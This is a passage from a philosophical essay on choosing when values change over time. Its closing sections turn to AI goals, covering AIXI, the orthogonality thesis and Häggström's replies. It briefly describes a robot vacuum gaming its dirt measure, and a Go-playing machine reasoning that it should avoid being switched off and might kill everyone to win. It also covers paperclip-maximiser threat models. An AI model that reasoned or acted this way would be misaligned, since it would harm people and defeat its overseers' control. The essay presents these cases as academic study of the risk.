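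Maxmin also depends on comparing utilities across the columns. Under the theorem, the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, so we could multiply the second column by ten without changing the preferences it represents. The minimum would then be 80 for going, 20 for staying and 40 for the secondment, and going would be the best option under Maxmin. Marta would need a further reason to put the columns on a common scale. The other two rules don't have this problem, but they often leave her with several permissible options.

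### When there is always something better

In other cases, a person can compare every option and still find that none is best. Suppose Idris can name any whole number, and his parents will live that many extra days in good health. He prefers more days to fewer, so whatever number he names, a higher one would have been better. No number is optimal or even maximal. Idris still has to name one, because refusing would give his parents no extra days.

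The usual suggestion is to *satisfice*, or choose an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon complained in 1955 that optimizing demands too much of people. *We Are Optimizers* defends optimizing by pointing out that satisficing can itself serve an optimal result. Someone looking for lunch might take the first decent sandwich because she would rather spend her time on other things than visit every café in town.

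That explains the sandwich case but not Idris's. He loses nothing by naming a higher number, and there is no optimal result that satisficing could help him reach. If it is reasonable for him to stop at some number, it must be reasonable to choose an option while knowing of a better one.

How much guidance he gets depends on his utilities. Suppose each extra day matters less to him than the last, so that his utility for *n* days is

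$$u(n) = 100 - \frac{100}{n}$$

If he names 100, his utility is 99, and no other number could gain him more than one point. He can replace "best" with "within a point of the limit". But if every day matters as much as the one before, his utility has no limit. By his values, a million is still better than ten, but any threshold he chooses for "good enough" will be partly arbitrary.

### Plans that can always be extended

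The philosopher John Pollock thought that ordinary planning has a similar difficulty. In *Against Optimality*, he begins by arguing that people and machines can't choose well by evaluating one action at a time. Suppose someone has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Moving either metal alone is worth 10, and moving both in one trip is worth only 15 because overloading the truck might damage its springs. If we compare individual actions, the overloaded trip is best. But two trips would be worth 20 if there is time for both, so we have to evaluate groups of actions, or plans.

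We can't always choose the plan with the highest expected utility, though. In another of Pollock's examples, an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to the first office is worth 10, and to the second, 8. The first plan looks best until we consider delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery, which might be worth 13. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is better still, at 15, and we can go on adding useful errands to either plan. If a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan is better, the robot shouldn't adopt any plan.

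One could stop this by considering only *universal plans*, which specify what an agent will do in every situation for the rest of its existence and so leave nothing to add. But an agent that recognised just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

He concludes that optimal plans aren't even well defined outside "toy problems", which have a small, fixed set of relevant actions and conditions. In his example, a person has 300 chances to press buttons, each of which makes a robot arm try to lift one of 300 blocks. Half the blocks are probably greasy, and the arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only a tenth of the time. Each block removed earns $100, and each press costs $2. People quickly see that they should press each button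 once. A first press is worth $53 on average, whereas pressing again for a block that is still there is worth only $8, because that block must be greasy. "Best" has a clear meaning here only because the rules exclude everything else the person might do.

Pollock's claim that optimality is undefined seems too strong. We could call a small plan best if it is part of the best universal plan, assuming there is one. His figures show that no real agent could find that plan by going through the possibilities, though it might still exist. But this definition wouldn't help anyone decide what to do, and Pollock wanted a theory that agents could use.

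He suggests that an agent should evaluate its *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It should adopt a new plan if doing so would increase the master plan's expected utility. The robot can then adopt the plan to go to the first office because this is better than doing nothing, and add the trip to the charger when it thinks of it. It can also drop a plan when it finds a better one. The agent looks for something better than what it was going to do, rather than the best action, and unlike satisficing, this requires no threshold.

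However, the order in which an agent thinks of its plans can affect which plan it ends up with. Suppose Marta accepts the post, then decides to rent out her flat and learn the language. Each step improves her master plan. She might have done better still by staying and rebuilding the sea wall, but she may never consider changing all three decisions at once. If she considers only one change at a time, staying might look worse at every step, since she would have nowhere to live once she had rented out her flat.

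## What is best when values change during the action

Moving abroad might change what Marta values. After a few years on the barrage, she might hardly miss home and think much better of the move than she does today. So the standard for which action is best may depend on which action she takes.

### Three rows of numbers

Suppose Marta now assigns a utility of 5 to going and 6 to staying. She knows from colleagues who faced similar offers how each choice would affect her. If she goes, she will come to love the work and lose interest in the life she left. If she stays, she will find the sea wall fairly satisfying, but will follow the news about the barrage and wish she were there.

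| | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Her values now | 5 | 6 |
| Her values after going | 9 | 2 |
| Her values after staying | 8 | 4 |

By her present values, staying scores 6 and going scores 5, so staying is best. But she could also judge each choice by the values it would give her. Going would then score 9 and staying 4, so going would be best.

If we triple the numbers in the last row, then after staying she gives going 24 and staying 12. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the new numbers represent the same preferences. But staying now scores higher, 12 to 9. We could get a similar result by instead subtracting 6 from both numbers in the row above the last. Going would then score 3 and staying 4.

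Marta's preferences are the same in all three versions, so comparing 9 with 4 means nothing until we have a reason to put the rows on a common scale. Comparisons within a row don't have this problem. However we rescale the numbers, she now prefers staying, and later she would prefer going, whether she had stayed or gone.

### Glad or sorry either way

Her later preferences might also have agreed with whatever she chose, or disagreed with it:

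| | Going, if she would endorse either choice | Staying, if she would endorse either choice | Going, if she would regret either choice | Staying, if she would regret either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After going | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| After staying | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives an example in which regret is unavoidable. Someone knows that if she marries, she will adopt such exacting ideals of marriage that she will prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married. Trying to avoid regret therefore can't help her choose.

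People more often reason the other way and do something because they will be glad they did it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this reasoning with the case of Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding whether to conceive now or in three months. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived later would not have this risk. If Deborah conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but hardly anyone would think this makes conceiving now a good idea.

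Pettigrew finds two mistakes in Deborah's reasoning. She ignores her present values, which strongly favour waiting. She also asks how she would later rank the child she had against a child she never had, when she should ask how good her life with each child would be by the values she would have in that life.

He supports the second point with an example about food. One pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes him hate both, though he hates the ice cream slightly less. The diner must choose between the first pill followed by sorbet and the second followed by ice cream. Either way, he will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, but it still seems obvious that he should take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet.

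The example is convincing but easy, because we assume that the diner's only aim is to enjoy his dessert, and that this aim stays constant while his tastes change. Marta may have no similar constant aim by which to compare a life on the barrage with a life at home.

### Keeping to present values

One way to avoid comparing the rows is to use only the top one. Williams's view suggests this rule, since he thinks a person's reasons depend on the motivations she already has. The rule can still take the future into account. If Marta cares now about being content in ten years, her present score of 5 for going already includes that concern, and adding something for her later contentment would count it twice.

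The rule is harder to accept when someone doesn't care about the future. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, imagines a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may spend his life disabled and cursing his younger self, but he says he doesn't care at all. If that is true and only present desires count, he may have no reason to be careful.

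On Sobel's principle, people's future reasons give them reasons now, so the hiker would have a present reason. Sobel defends the principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns. Shemmer objects that this defense assumes what Sobel has to prove, that a person's future concerns already count. They don't count now just because he will have them later, just as having a birthday in ten years gives him no reason to celebrate it today.

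The principle also seems to demand too much. Shemmer imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about making money. He sees nothing attractive in that life now, and it would be odd if he had to give up philosophy for banking now to make things easier for his future self.

Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes count now. People often fail to recognise what they currently care about, so they can have good reason to adopt a stable policy of taking the future seriously. This is probably true of most reckless hikers, who care more about their legs than they admit. The argument doesn't apply to a hiker who has understood himself correctly, or to Marta, who isn't mistaken about what she wants today.

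### Planning around a later self

Even if Marta chooses a plan using only her present values, she may have to carry it out after her values have changed. The economist Robert Strotz studied this difficulty in people whose preferences between earlier and later consumption shift over time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he distinguished people who don't foresee the shift from those who plan around it and those who restrict their later choices in advance.

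Suppose the firm changes its offer. Marta can stay, or she can go for a year and then decide whether to come home or settle abroad. She would most like to go and come back, but a year abroad would change her mind:

| Plan | Her values now | Her values after a year abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | |
| Go and come back | 10 | 4 |
| Go and settle | 2 | 9 |

If Marta is *naive*, she goes because she expects to come back and get 10. A year later she prefers to settle, so she does. That outcome is worth only 2 by the values she held when she made the plan, the worst result in the table.

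If she practises what Strotz called *consistent planning*, she considers only plans that she would carry out. She knows she wouldn't come back, so her options are staying (6) and settling (2), and she stays.

She does better still if she can *bind herself*, for example by asking the firm to promise her job abroad to somebody else after a year. If arranging this reduces her total by 1, she gets 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than she gets by staying.

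In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) complained that economists, including Strotz, had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without dealing with self-control, which they themselves considered the heart of the problem. Their complaint fits a man who locks away his cigarettes, since he may still want to quit while hunting for the key. It fits Marta less well, because after a year abroad she would want to settle and wouldn't be struggling with temptation. She would see the firm's promise to her replacement as an obstacle that a stranger had left in her way.

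All three strategies use Marta's values at the time of planning as the standard. They are ways for her to get what she wants now from a later self who will want something else, but they don't justify putting her earlier wishes ahead of her later ones.

### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known example of this, a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit a large estate in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as somebody else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

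His wife may reasonably think that the middle-aged man can't release her from a promise she made to the young one. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) defends a theory that makes sense of this, on which a person's identity over time is nothing more than physical and psychological continuity. Psychological connections can be weak or strong, and where they are weak we may speak of an earlier and a later self, much as we speak of two people.

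But this way of speaking doesn't clearly help the young man. If his middle-aged successor is almost another person, then the young man has arranged to give away what is almost someone else's land. He would need some authority over his successor to do that, and it is harder to see where that authority could come from if the connection between them is weaker.

Many people side with the young nobleman, but this may be because he has the better cause. In a reversed case, a young reactionary fears that he will grow soft. He signs a document that will evict the peasants when he inherits, and he makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. In middle age he has become kind, and he begs her to help him stop the evictions. Few people would want her to refuse. If we side with the generous self in both cases, we are probably judging the ideals, with little regard to when each man holds them. A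 realist can say that the generous ideals are in fact better. A Humean can reply that we are applying our own values, which favour the peasants in both cases.

The young nobleman also wants the peasants to have the land whatever he later thinks. Many desires are different, and Bykvist points out that some are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want something only if we will still want it when the time comes. Pettigrew describes a man whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a thrilling theme park when he is ninety. He would love to go now, but he has no reason to pay for the trip if he expects to hate theme parks by then. By contrast, someone who wants to be honest in the future usually wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty.

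This helps people who use present values avoid some foolish results, because they can stop counting a desire once it ends if the person wanted it satisfied only while it lasted. If Marta wants to stay only because she enjoys her present routine, and would stop missing it within a month, the routine gives her a weak reason to stay. But if she thinks she ought to be near her family, she won't be reassured to hear that she will soon stop thinking so.

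### Reasons without a date

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), attributed the whole difficulty to basing reasons on desires. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, sets out the consequences that Nagel found absurd. If only present desires count, Marta might know that she will badly want to speak Portuguese in five years and still have no reason to start learning it. She might also have a reason to prepare for something she will later have reason not to do, or even to do something today that she will have reason to undo tomorrow.

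Nagel thought someone who accepts these results treats her future self as less real than her present one. He proposed that genuine reasons are timeless. If something will be worth having in five years, a person already has reason to prepare for it. Her desires affect what she should do only indirectly, by affecting which outcomes are good.

On this view, none of the three rows settles whether Marta should go. She needs to know which life would be better by a standard that applies at every date, and Nagel's principle doesn't provide one. According to MacIntosh, Nagel didn't claim to know what the timeless reasons are, and preventing conflicts between earlier and later reasons may leave only a universal morality. Such a morality might decide what the nobleman should do with his land, but it is less likely to decide whether Marta should build a barrage or a sea wall.

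A more modest idea is that people should care equally about every part of their lives. Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) uses dental care to explain the usual argument for this. It makes sense to put up with the dentist today because the same person who bears the discomfort will be compensated with healthier teeth later.

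The argument works for teeth because the patient wants healthy teeth both now and later. But if the nobleman abandons his ideals and enjoys a comfortable old age, the comfort compensates him only by the values he holds when old, and his younger self would consider it part of the loss. Brink notes that neutrality about time is compatible with any theory of what is good for a person. We therefore can't use it to choose among those theories when her values at different times conflict.

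MacIntosh defends the view that reasons come from desires by arguing that rational people wouldn't face the worst of these conflicts. Someone's present values usually give her reason to keep them, because holding them leads her to promote what she values. The same argument applies to machines with goals. But a prisoner who cares only about getting a short sentence might find that others will help him only if he comes to care about keeping agreements. His old value then gives him reason to acquire the new one. If people acquired new values only in this way, their later values would tend to suit their earlier ones.

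This gives Marta a reason not to seek out values that would lead her to act against what she now cares about. But people's values also change because they get older, have children or spend every day with new colleagues. If Marta expects her values to change whatever she does, she still has to decide how much her later values should count.

### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Someone who decides for a group can rely on her own beliefs, as long as they take account of the evidence, because everyone in the group wants accurate beliefs. But the others could complain if she relied on her own values alone. So Pettigrew uses present beliefs and takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. Leaving out past selves for simplicity, the score of an action *a* is

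$$U(a) = \alpha\,U_{\text{now}}(a) + (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{after } a}(a)$$

where *α* is the weight Marta gives her present self, from 0 to 1. Using the numbers in the first table, going scores 5*α* + 9(1 − *α*) and staying scores 6*α* + 4(1 − *α*). She should go if *α* is less than 5/6, and stay if it is more. The number that each later self gives to the option she didn't take never enters the sum, which is why Pettigrew thinks that certain regret and certain endorsement raise no special problem.

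The other selves' complaint is weaker than it seems. If Marta goes, the woman who would have followed the barrage in the news will never exist, so she can't complain that Marta ignored her. It is also unclear whether the values of past selves should count. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but has now lost all interest in music. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. If her past selves' values had enough weight, she should join the band, even though she doesn't expect her interest to return.

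Which action is best depends largely on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew suggests that a self should count for less the further its values are from a person's present ones. He applies this to Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Fernando's later values are far from his present ones, so they get little weight, and he should commit the money. If his later self cared even more about keeping it, that self would get even less weight, so it couldn't decide the outcome just by having extreme values.

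The same rule would apply if Fernando were selfish now and expected to become generous. His generous self would be just as distant and would get just as little weight, so by that rule it could be best for him to tie up the money where his later self couldn't reach it. Most people want the rule's answer in the original case, but as with the nobleman, our confidence in it seems to come from approving of what Fernando values.

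Pettigrew also acknowledges that his sums can change when we describe the same outcomes in more or less detail. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves would care about. Marta would then have to list details that don't matter to her yet, and she may not know what they are.

### Each life by the values of the person leading it

To compare two lives, Bykvist asks how strongly a person would favour each one if she were leading it. After going, Marta would give going a 9, and after staying, she would give staying a 4. Bykvist would have her compare these two numbers and ignore the present row. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), he applies the same idea to prudent action and holds that how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

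He arrives at this rule by rejecting several others. One is to judge the choice by the values Marta will actually have. If she would endorse either choice, this makes going best if she goes and staying best if she stays. She would then have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what to do, which would leave her nothing to decide.

Another rule, which Bykvist calls *Dominance*, requires only comparisons within a row. It counts one life as better than another if the person would prefer it whichever of the two she led. In the first table, Dominance favours going however we rescale the rows. But Bykvist thinks it gives the wrong answer in cases like this one:

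| | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| After going | 0 | −2 |
| After staying | 8 | 6 |

Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative ones that she disfavours it, and 0 that she is neutral. Whether she went or stayed, she would prefer going. But she would be neutral about her life if she went and happy with it if she stayed, so it is hard to believe that going would be better for her.

Dominance can also lead in a circle when there are three options. Suppose Marta would rank them as follows:

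| After choosing | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Going | Secondment, going, staying |
| Staying | Going, staying, secondment |
| Secondment | Staying, secondment, going |

She would prefer going to staying whether she went or stayed, so Dominance ranks going above staying. For the same reason, it ranks staying above the secondment and the secondment above going. No option is therefore best, even though her preferences are consistent after each choice.

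Bykvist's rule avoids these problems, but it counts Marta's satisfaction with a life no matter how she came to be satisfied. If a pill would make her ecstatic about building empty towers, the rule seems to imply that she should take it. Bykvist can resist this implication because he assumes that the relevant attitudes are already rational, autonomous and authentic, and he allows that some lives may be more worth wanting than others. These restrictions probably give the right answer about the pill. But the rule then depends largely on a judgment about which changes are acceptable, and a Humean has to explain that judgment without saying that some final values are better than others.

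His model also leaves out the conflict Marta faces today. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and says that conflicts over time need separate treatment. So his rule gives no weight to her present preference for staying, though she is the one who has to choose.

### Putting the selves on one scale

Pettigrew and Bykvist both have to compare numbers from different rows. The table below shows how rescaling one row at a time affects their rules. Pettigrew's rule gives equal weight to Marta's present and later selves, and the table lists the score for going first.

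| Rule | Original numbers | Last row tripled | Middle row reduced by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values only | Stay (5 to 6) | Stay (5 to 6) | Stay (5 to 6) |
| Dominance | Go | Go | Go |
| Pettigrew | Go (7 to 5) | Stay (7 to 9) | Stay (4 to 5) |
| Bykvist | Go (9 to 4) | Stay (9 to 12) | Stay (3 to 4) |

An obvious suggestion is to assign utility 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse things. Each new horror becomes the new 0 on his scale and raises the utilities of the outcomes above it, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises even though he wants it no more than before.

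The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person could compare others by imagining being each of them. Marta would ask whether she would rather be her later self on the barrage or her later self at home. But the comparison depends on how accurately she imagines each self, and she may find it hardest to imagine the selves whose values differ most from her own.

She also cannot fully fix her later scale by looking for something she will always value equally, such as chocolate ice cream. She will eat it either abroad or at home, and moving will change how much she values every complete life that includes it. At most, she can say that swapping vanilla for chocolate will always make the same difference to her. This would fix the scale's unit but not its zero, and the last column of the table shows that the zero matters too.

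Pettigrew's own solution is to have Marta compare a change in her utility for one outcome with the gap between her utilities for two outcomes. Her present utilities for staying and going differ by 1. Suppose she judges that after going, her utility for going would be higher by four times that gap, and her utility for staying would be lower by the same amount. Her later utilities must then be 9 for going and 2 for staying. If she makes the same kind of judgment about the values she would have after staying, we can no longer triple the last row without contradicting her.

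This fixes the scale only if Marta can judge how much more she would value going than she does now, which is already a comparison between two selves. Pettigrew thinks people can do this because the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity, which shows in how much they hope for something, how disappointed they are to miss it and what they would risk to get it. That seems reasonable for someone looking back on a change, but Marta has to make the judgment beforehand.

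### Values that nobody can foresee from inside

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about people who can't make that judgment in advance. As Pettigrew explains in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values, and *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. Having a first child may be both. In one of Paul's examples, someone has one chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but that no human could understand what it is like.

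Paul's challenge to decision theory runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose by expected utility, a person has to assign a utility to each outcome.
2. In some major choices, the utility of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for her to live through it.
3. She can't know what that would be like until she has made the choice.
4. So she can't assign the utilities she needs.

One reply is to treat an unknown utility like any other unknown. Suppose Marta learns that half the engineers who moved came to love it and half were miserable. She might think that, if she goes, she is equally likely to value going at 9 or at 1, so its average utility by her later values is 5. That is still higher than the 4 she would give to staying if she stayed. She can make this comparison without imagining what either life would feel like.

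Paul answers that a person who chose to have a child because of such figures, and set aside her own sense of what it would be like, wouldn't be choosing *authentically*. This may be a loss, but it isn't obviously a failure of reasoning, since people trust their doctors about treatments they can't imagine. A more practical problem is that, to use the figures, Marta must assume that she resembles the other engineers and that their contentment would count as a 9 on her own scale.

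Paul suggests that people can instead choose for *revelation*, to find out what a new life is like and who they will become. Someone who cares about this now can have a reason to become a parent without predicting whether she will enjoy it. But Callard's objection to a general wish for new preferences applies here too, since staying childless might reveal just as much.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a similar problem in "Big Decisions" (2006). She used *opting* for an irreversible choice that is likely to transform the chooser's beliefs and desires, that the chooser makes knowing both facts, and that leaves them thinking about the life they rejected. It differs from *picking*, as when someone takes one of two identical tins from a shelf, which is easy because it doesn't matter which tin they take. Opting is hard because the chooser may have no standard for assessing the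 choice that they would accept both before and after making it.

Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who put off having children because his friends had become boring when they had theirs. Eventually he had a child and became just as boring, and he was happy. His happiness doesn't show that he was wrong to hesitate, since he had feared becoming someone content with such a life, and his earlier fear doesn't show that anything is wrong with his life now. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that we can judge whether a choice like his is rational by a standard he would accept both before and after having a child.

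She also observed that people often avoid opting by *drifting*. They take one small step after another and realize only later that they have made a big decision. Marta might accept a month's visit to the barrage, then a six-month secondment, then a flat by the harbour. Each step might be best by the values she had when she took it, even if her original values would have ranked the resulting life last.

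## AI agents with arbitrary goals

Engineers who build an artificial agent usually have to specify a goal for it, and the standard theory of such agents includes no test of whether that goal is a good one.

### Goals supplied from outside

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines a rational agent as one that takes the action with the highest expected score on a *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and what it already knew. The measure scores the results of the agent's behaviour, and the designer chooses it. In one example, a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up. The robot can then score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. This behaviour is rational under the book's definition, and the designer made the mistake by choosing that measure.

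Russell later criticised this approach, which he calls the *standard model*. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) explains that he thinks people can't specify their objectives precisely enough to avoid harmful surprises. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell would rather build machines that pursue people's objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are, which gives the machines an incentive to ask.

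The standard model takes ends as given, much as the modern Humean view does. But Idris's attachment to his parents is his own, while a machine's performance measure comes from its designer. A machine can score well on a measure it doesn't represent anywhere, just as a student can do well under a marking scheme she has never seen. So we can't assume that a machine's performance measure is also its final value.

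Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a number, its reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each an initial weight, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then follows the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward:

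$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

Here *h*₁:ₜ is a possible history of actions, observations and rewards up to step *t*, and *ν*^π is the probability the agent assigns to that history if it follows policy *π*. The reward at step *t* is *r*ₜ, and *γ*ₜ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for little. No computer could carry out this calculation in full. AIXI has to learn almost everything about its environment, but the formula includes no test of whether the reward is worth having.

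Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories, so the agent can have preferences about anything it might do or observe. This creates a difficulty because some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. After a certain history, the probabilities of the possible next steps might add up to only 0.9. One interpretation is that the missing 0.1 is a chance of death, in which case the agent needs utilities for histories that end. The other is that the agent has no idea what comes next. Their method for the second case amounts to assuming the worst continuation, and for ordinary rewards it gives AIXI's original formula.

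In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 2. Half the time, the risky action ends everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 in total, compared with 2/3 on average for always taking the risky one.

Suppose the agent in the example also assigns a utility of 1/2 to the ending itself. Always taking the risk is now worth 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, because the ending will almost certainly come eventually. Playing safe once before taking the risk is worth about 1.33, and playing safe ten times first is worth almost 1.5. Each extra delay raises the total, but an agent that delays forever gets only 1. The agent therefore has no best policy, just as Idris had no best number of days to name.

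Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which roughly means that what happens far enough in the future makes almost no difference to it. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition. The condition hardly restricts the content of the goal. An agent could aim to see as many paperclips as possible, provided that paperclips in the distant future count for very little.

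### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He allows for some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis is only about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than people, any goal they liked.

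Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with Hume's claim that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is good and have no motivation to pursue it. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, and he describes three ways. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The first possibility seems to be enough to support the thesis, since people often believe that something is wrong, feel reluctant to do it and do it anyway.

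Bostrom defends the claim that such machines are possible. Discussions of the thesis often confuse this claim with two others, that such machines are likely and that their goals are beyond rational criticism.

A realist can accept that such machines are possible. Bostrom illustrates this with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man could still be excellent at planning even if Parfit is right that he is irrational. A realist can say that the sand-counting machine is extremely good at pursuing something that isn't worth pursuing. A Kantian can say that it violates the requirements of rational willing, or that it doesn't really will anything, and still expect it to cover the island with counting equipment.

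Whether such machines are likely depends on how people build and train them. The LessWrong post *Arguing Orthogonality, Published Form* defends a version of the thesis in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both in theory, like AIXI, and physically. Second, if humans can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. Third, the same is true of any superintelligent machine that humans could build, directly or indirectly. Even the third step concerns only what people could build, not what they are likely to build.

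Bostrom's reason to expect strange goals is that a simple goal like counting sand would probably be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. That is plausible if designers write the machine's goal down, but less obviously true if the machine learns from enormous amounts of human writing.

Only the third claim depends on the Humean view. Humeans have to say that the sand-counter's goal isn't a mistake in itself, as they do about the man who counts blades of grass, while realists can call the goal worthless. Building the machine wouldn't settle this disagreement, because showing that an intelligent agent can have a pointless goal doesn't show that goals are beyond criticism.

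### Two senses of "intelligence"

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think the usual argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They state it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
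3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon say the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. A machine that surpassed people in nearly every domain would also surpass them at ethics, so it would presumably see that it shouldn't turn them into paperclips.

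Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine that plays Go. People who accept the argument expect the machine to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad. If it can realise what is relevant to winning, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it wouldn't also question its goal.

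Häggström replies that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. The machine can reflect on its goal, but it needs a standard for comparing that goal with others, and the standard it already has is winning at Go. Keeping the goal will nearly always be the best choice by that standard.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip machine couldn't rise above its goal and recognise that preserving ecosystems is better. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. If any change of goal proves that the machine had a different goal from the start, nothing could count as a counterexample. Humeans can argue similarly that Marta's values contained the answer all along, but their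 argument has the same weakness.

Häggström says that whether the Go machine would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins", the conclusion is false, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it. If it means "violates the Ten Commandments", the machine can recognize that the conclusion is true without caring about it.

The second half of this reply is much stronger than the first. People who say that killing everyone is bad aren't talking about Go, and a machine that understood them would know that. What matters is whether it could know that killing everyone was wrong and do it anyway. Häggström says it couldn't if three things were true:

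- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the *Moral Realism Tall Order* and admits it would defeat most of his reasoning if it were true. He doubts that all three claims are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Parfit accepted objective truths about reasons but denied that believing them always motivates people. A realist who agrees with Parfit can reject the third claim and accept the orthogonality thesis.

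The Tall Order might not protect people in any case. Häggström reports a hypothetical case from Bostrom in which pleasure is the only good. A superintelligent machine that acted on this truth would have strong reason to rearrange as much matter as it could into whatever form feels the most pleasure, and human bodies are probably far from that form.

One could also support Müller and Cannon by appealing to what "intelligent" means. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that evaluates as well as describes. If so, we might reasonably refuse to call a machine intelligent when it turns people into paperclips, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous. Bostrom chose a narrow sense of the word because he wanted to predict what machines would do, whether or not they deserved praise. Müller and Cannon need evidence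 that great skill at planning brings good goals with it, which a definition can't provide.

### A machine that gains by changing its goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe machines that would have reason to give up their original goals. In their simplest case, a machine wants Alice's help and promises her a reward. Suppose it cares only about paperclips and has promised her 10 of the 100 it will have if she helps. Without her help, it will have 20. Once she has helped, it would do better to keep all 100. Alice can see this, so she refuses to help.

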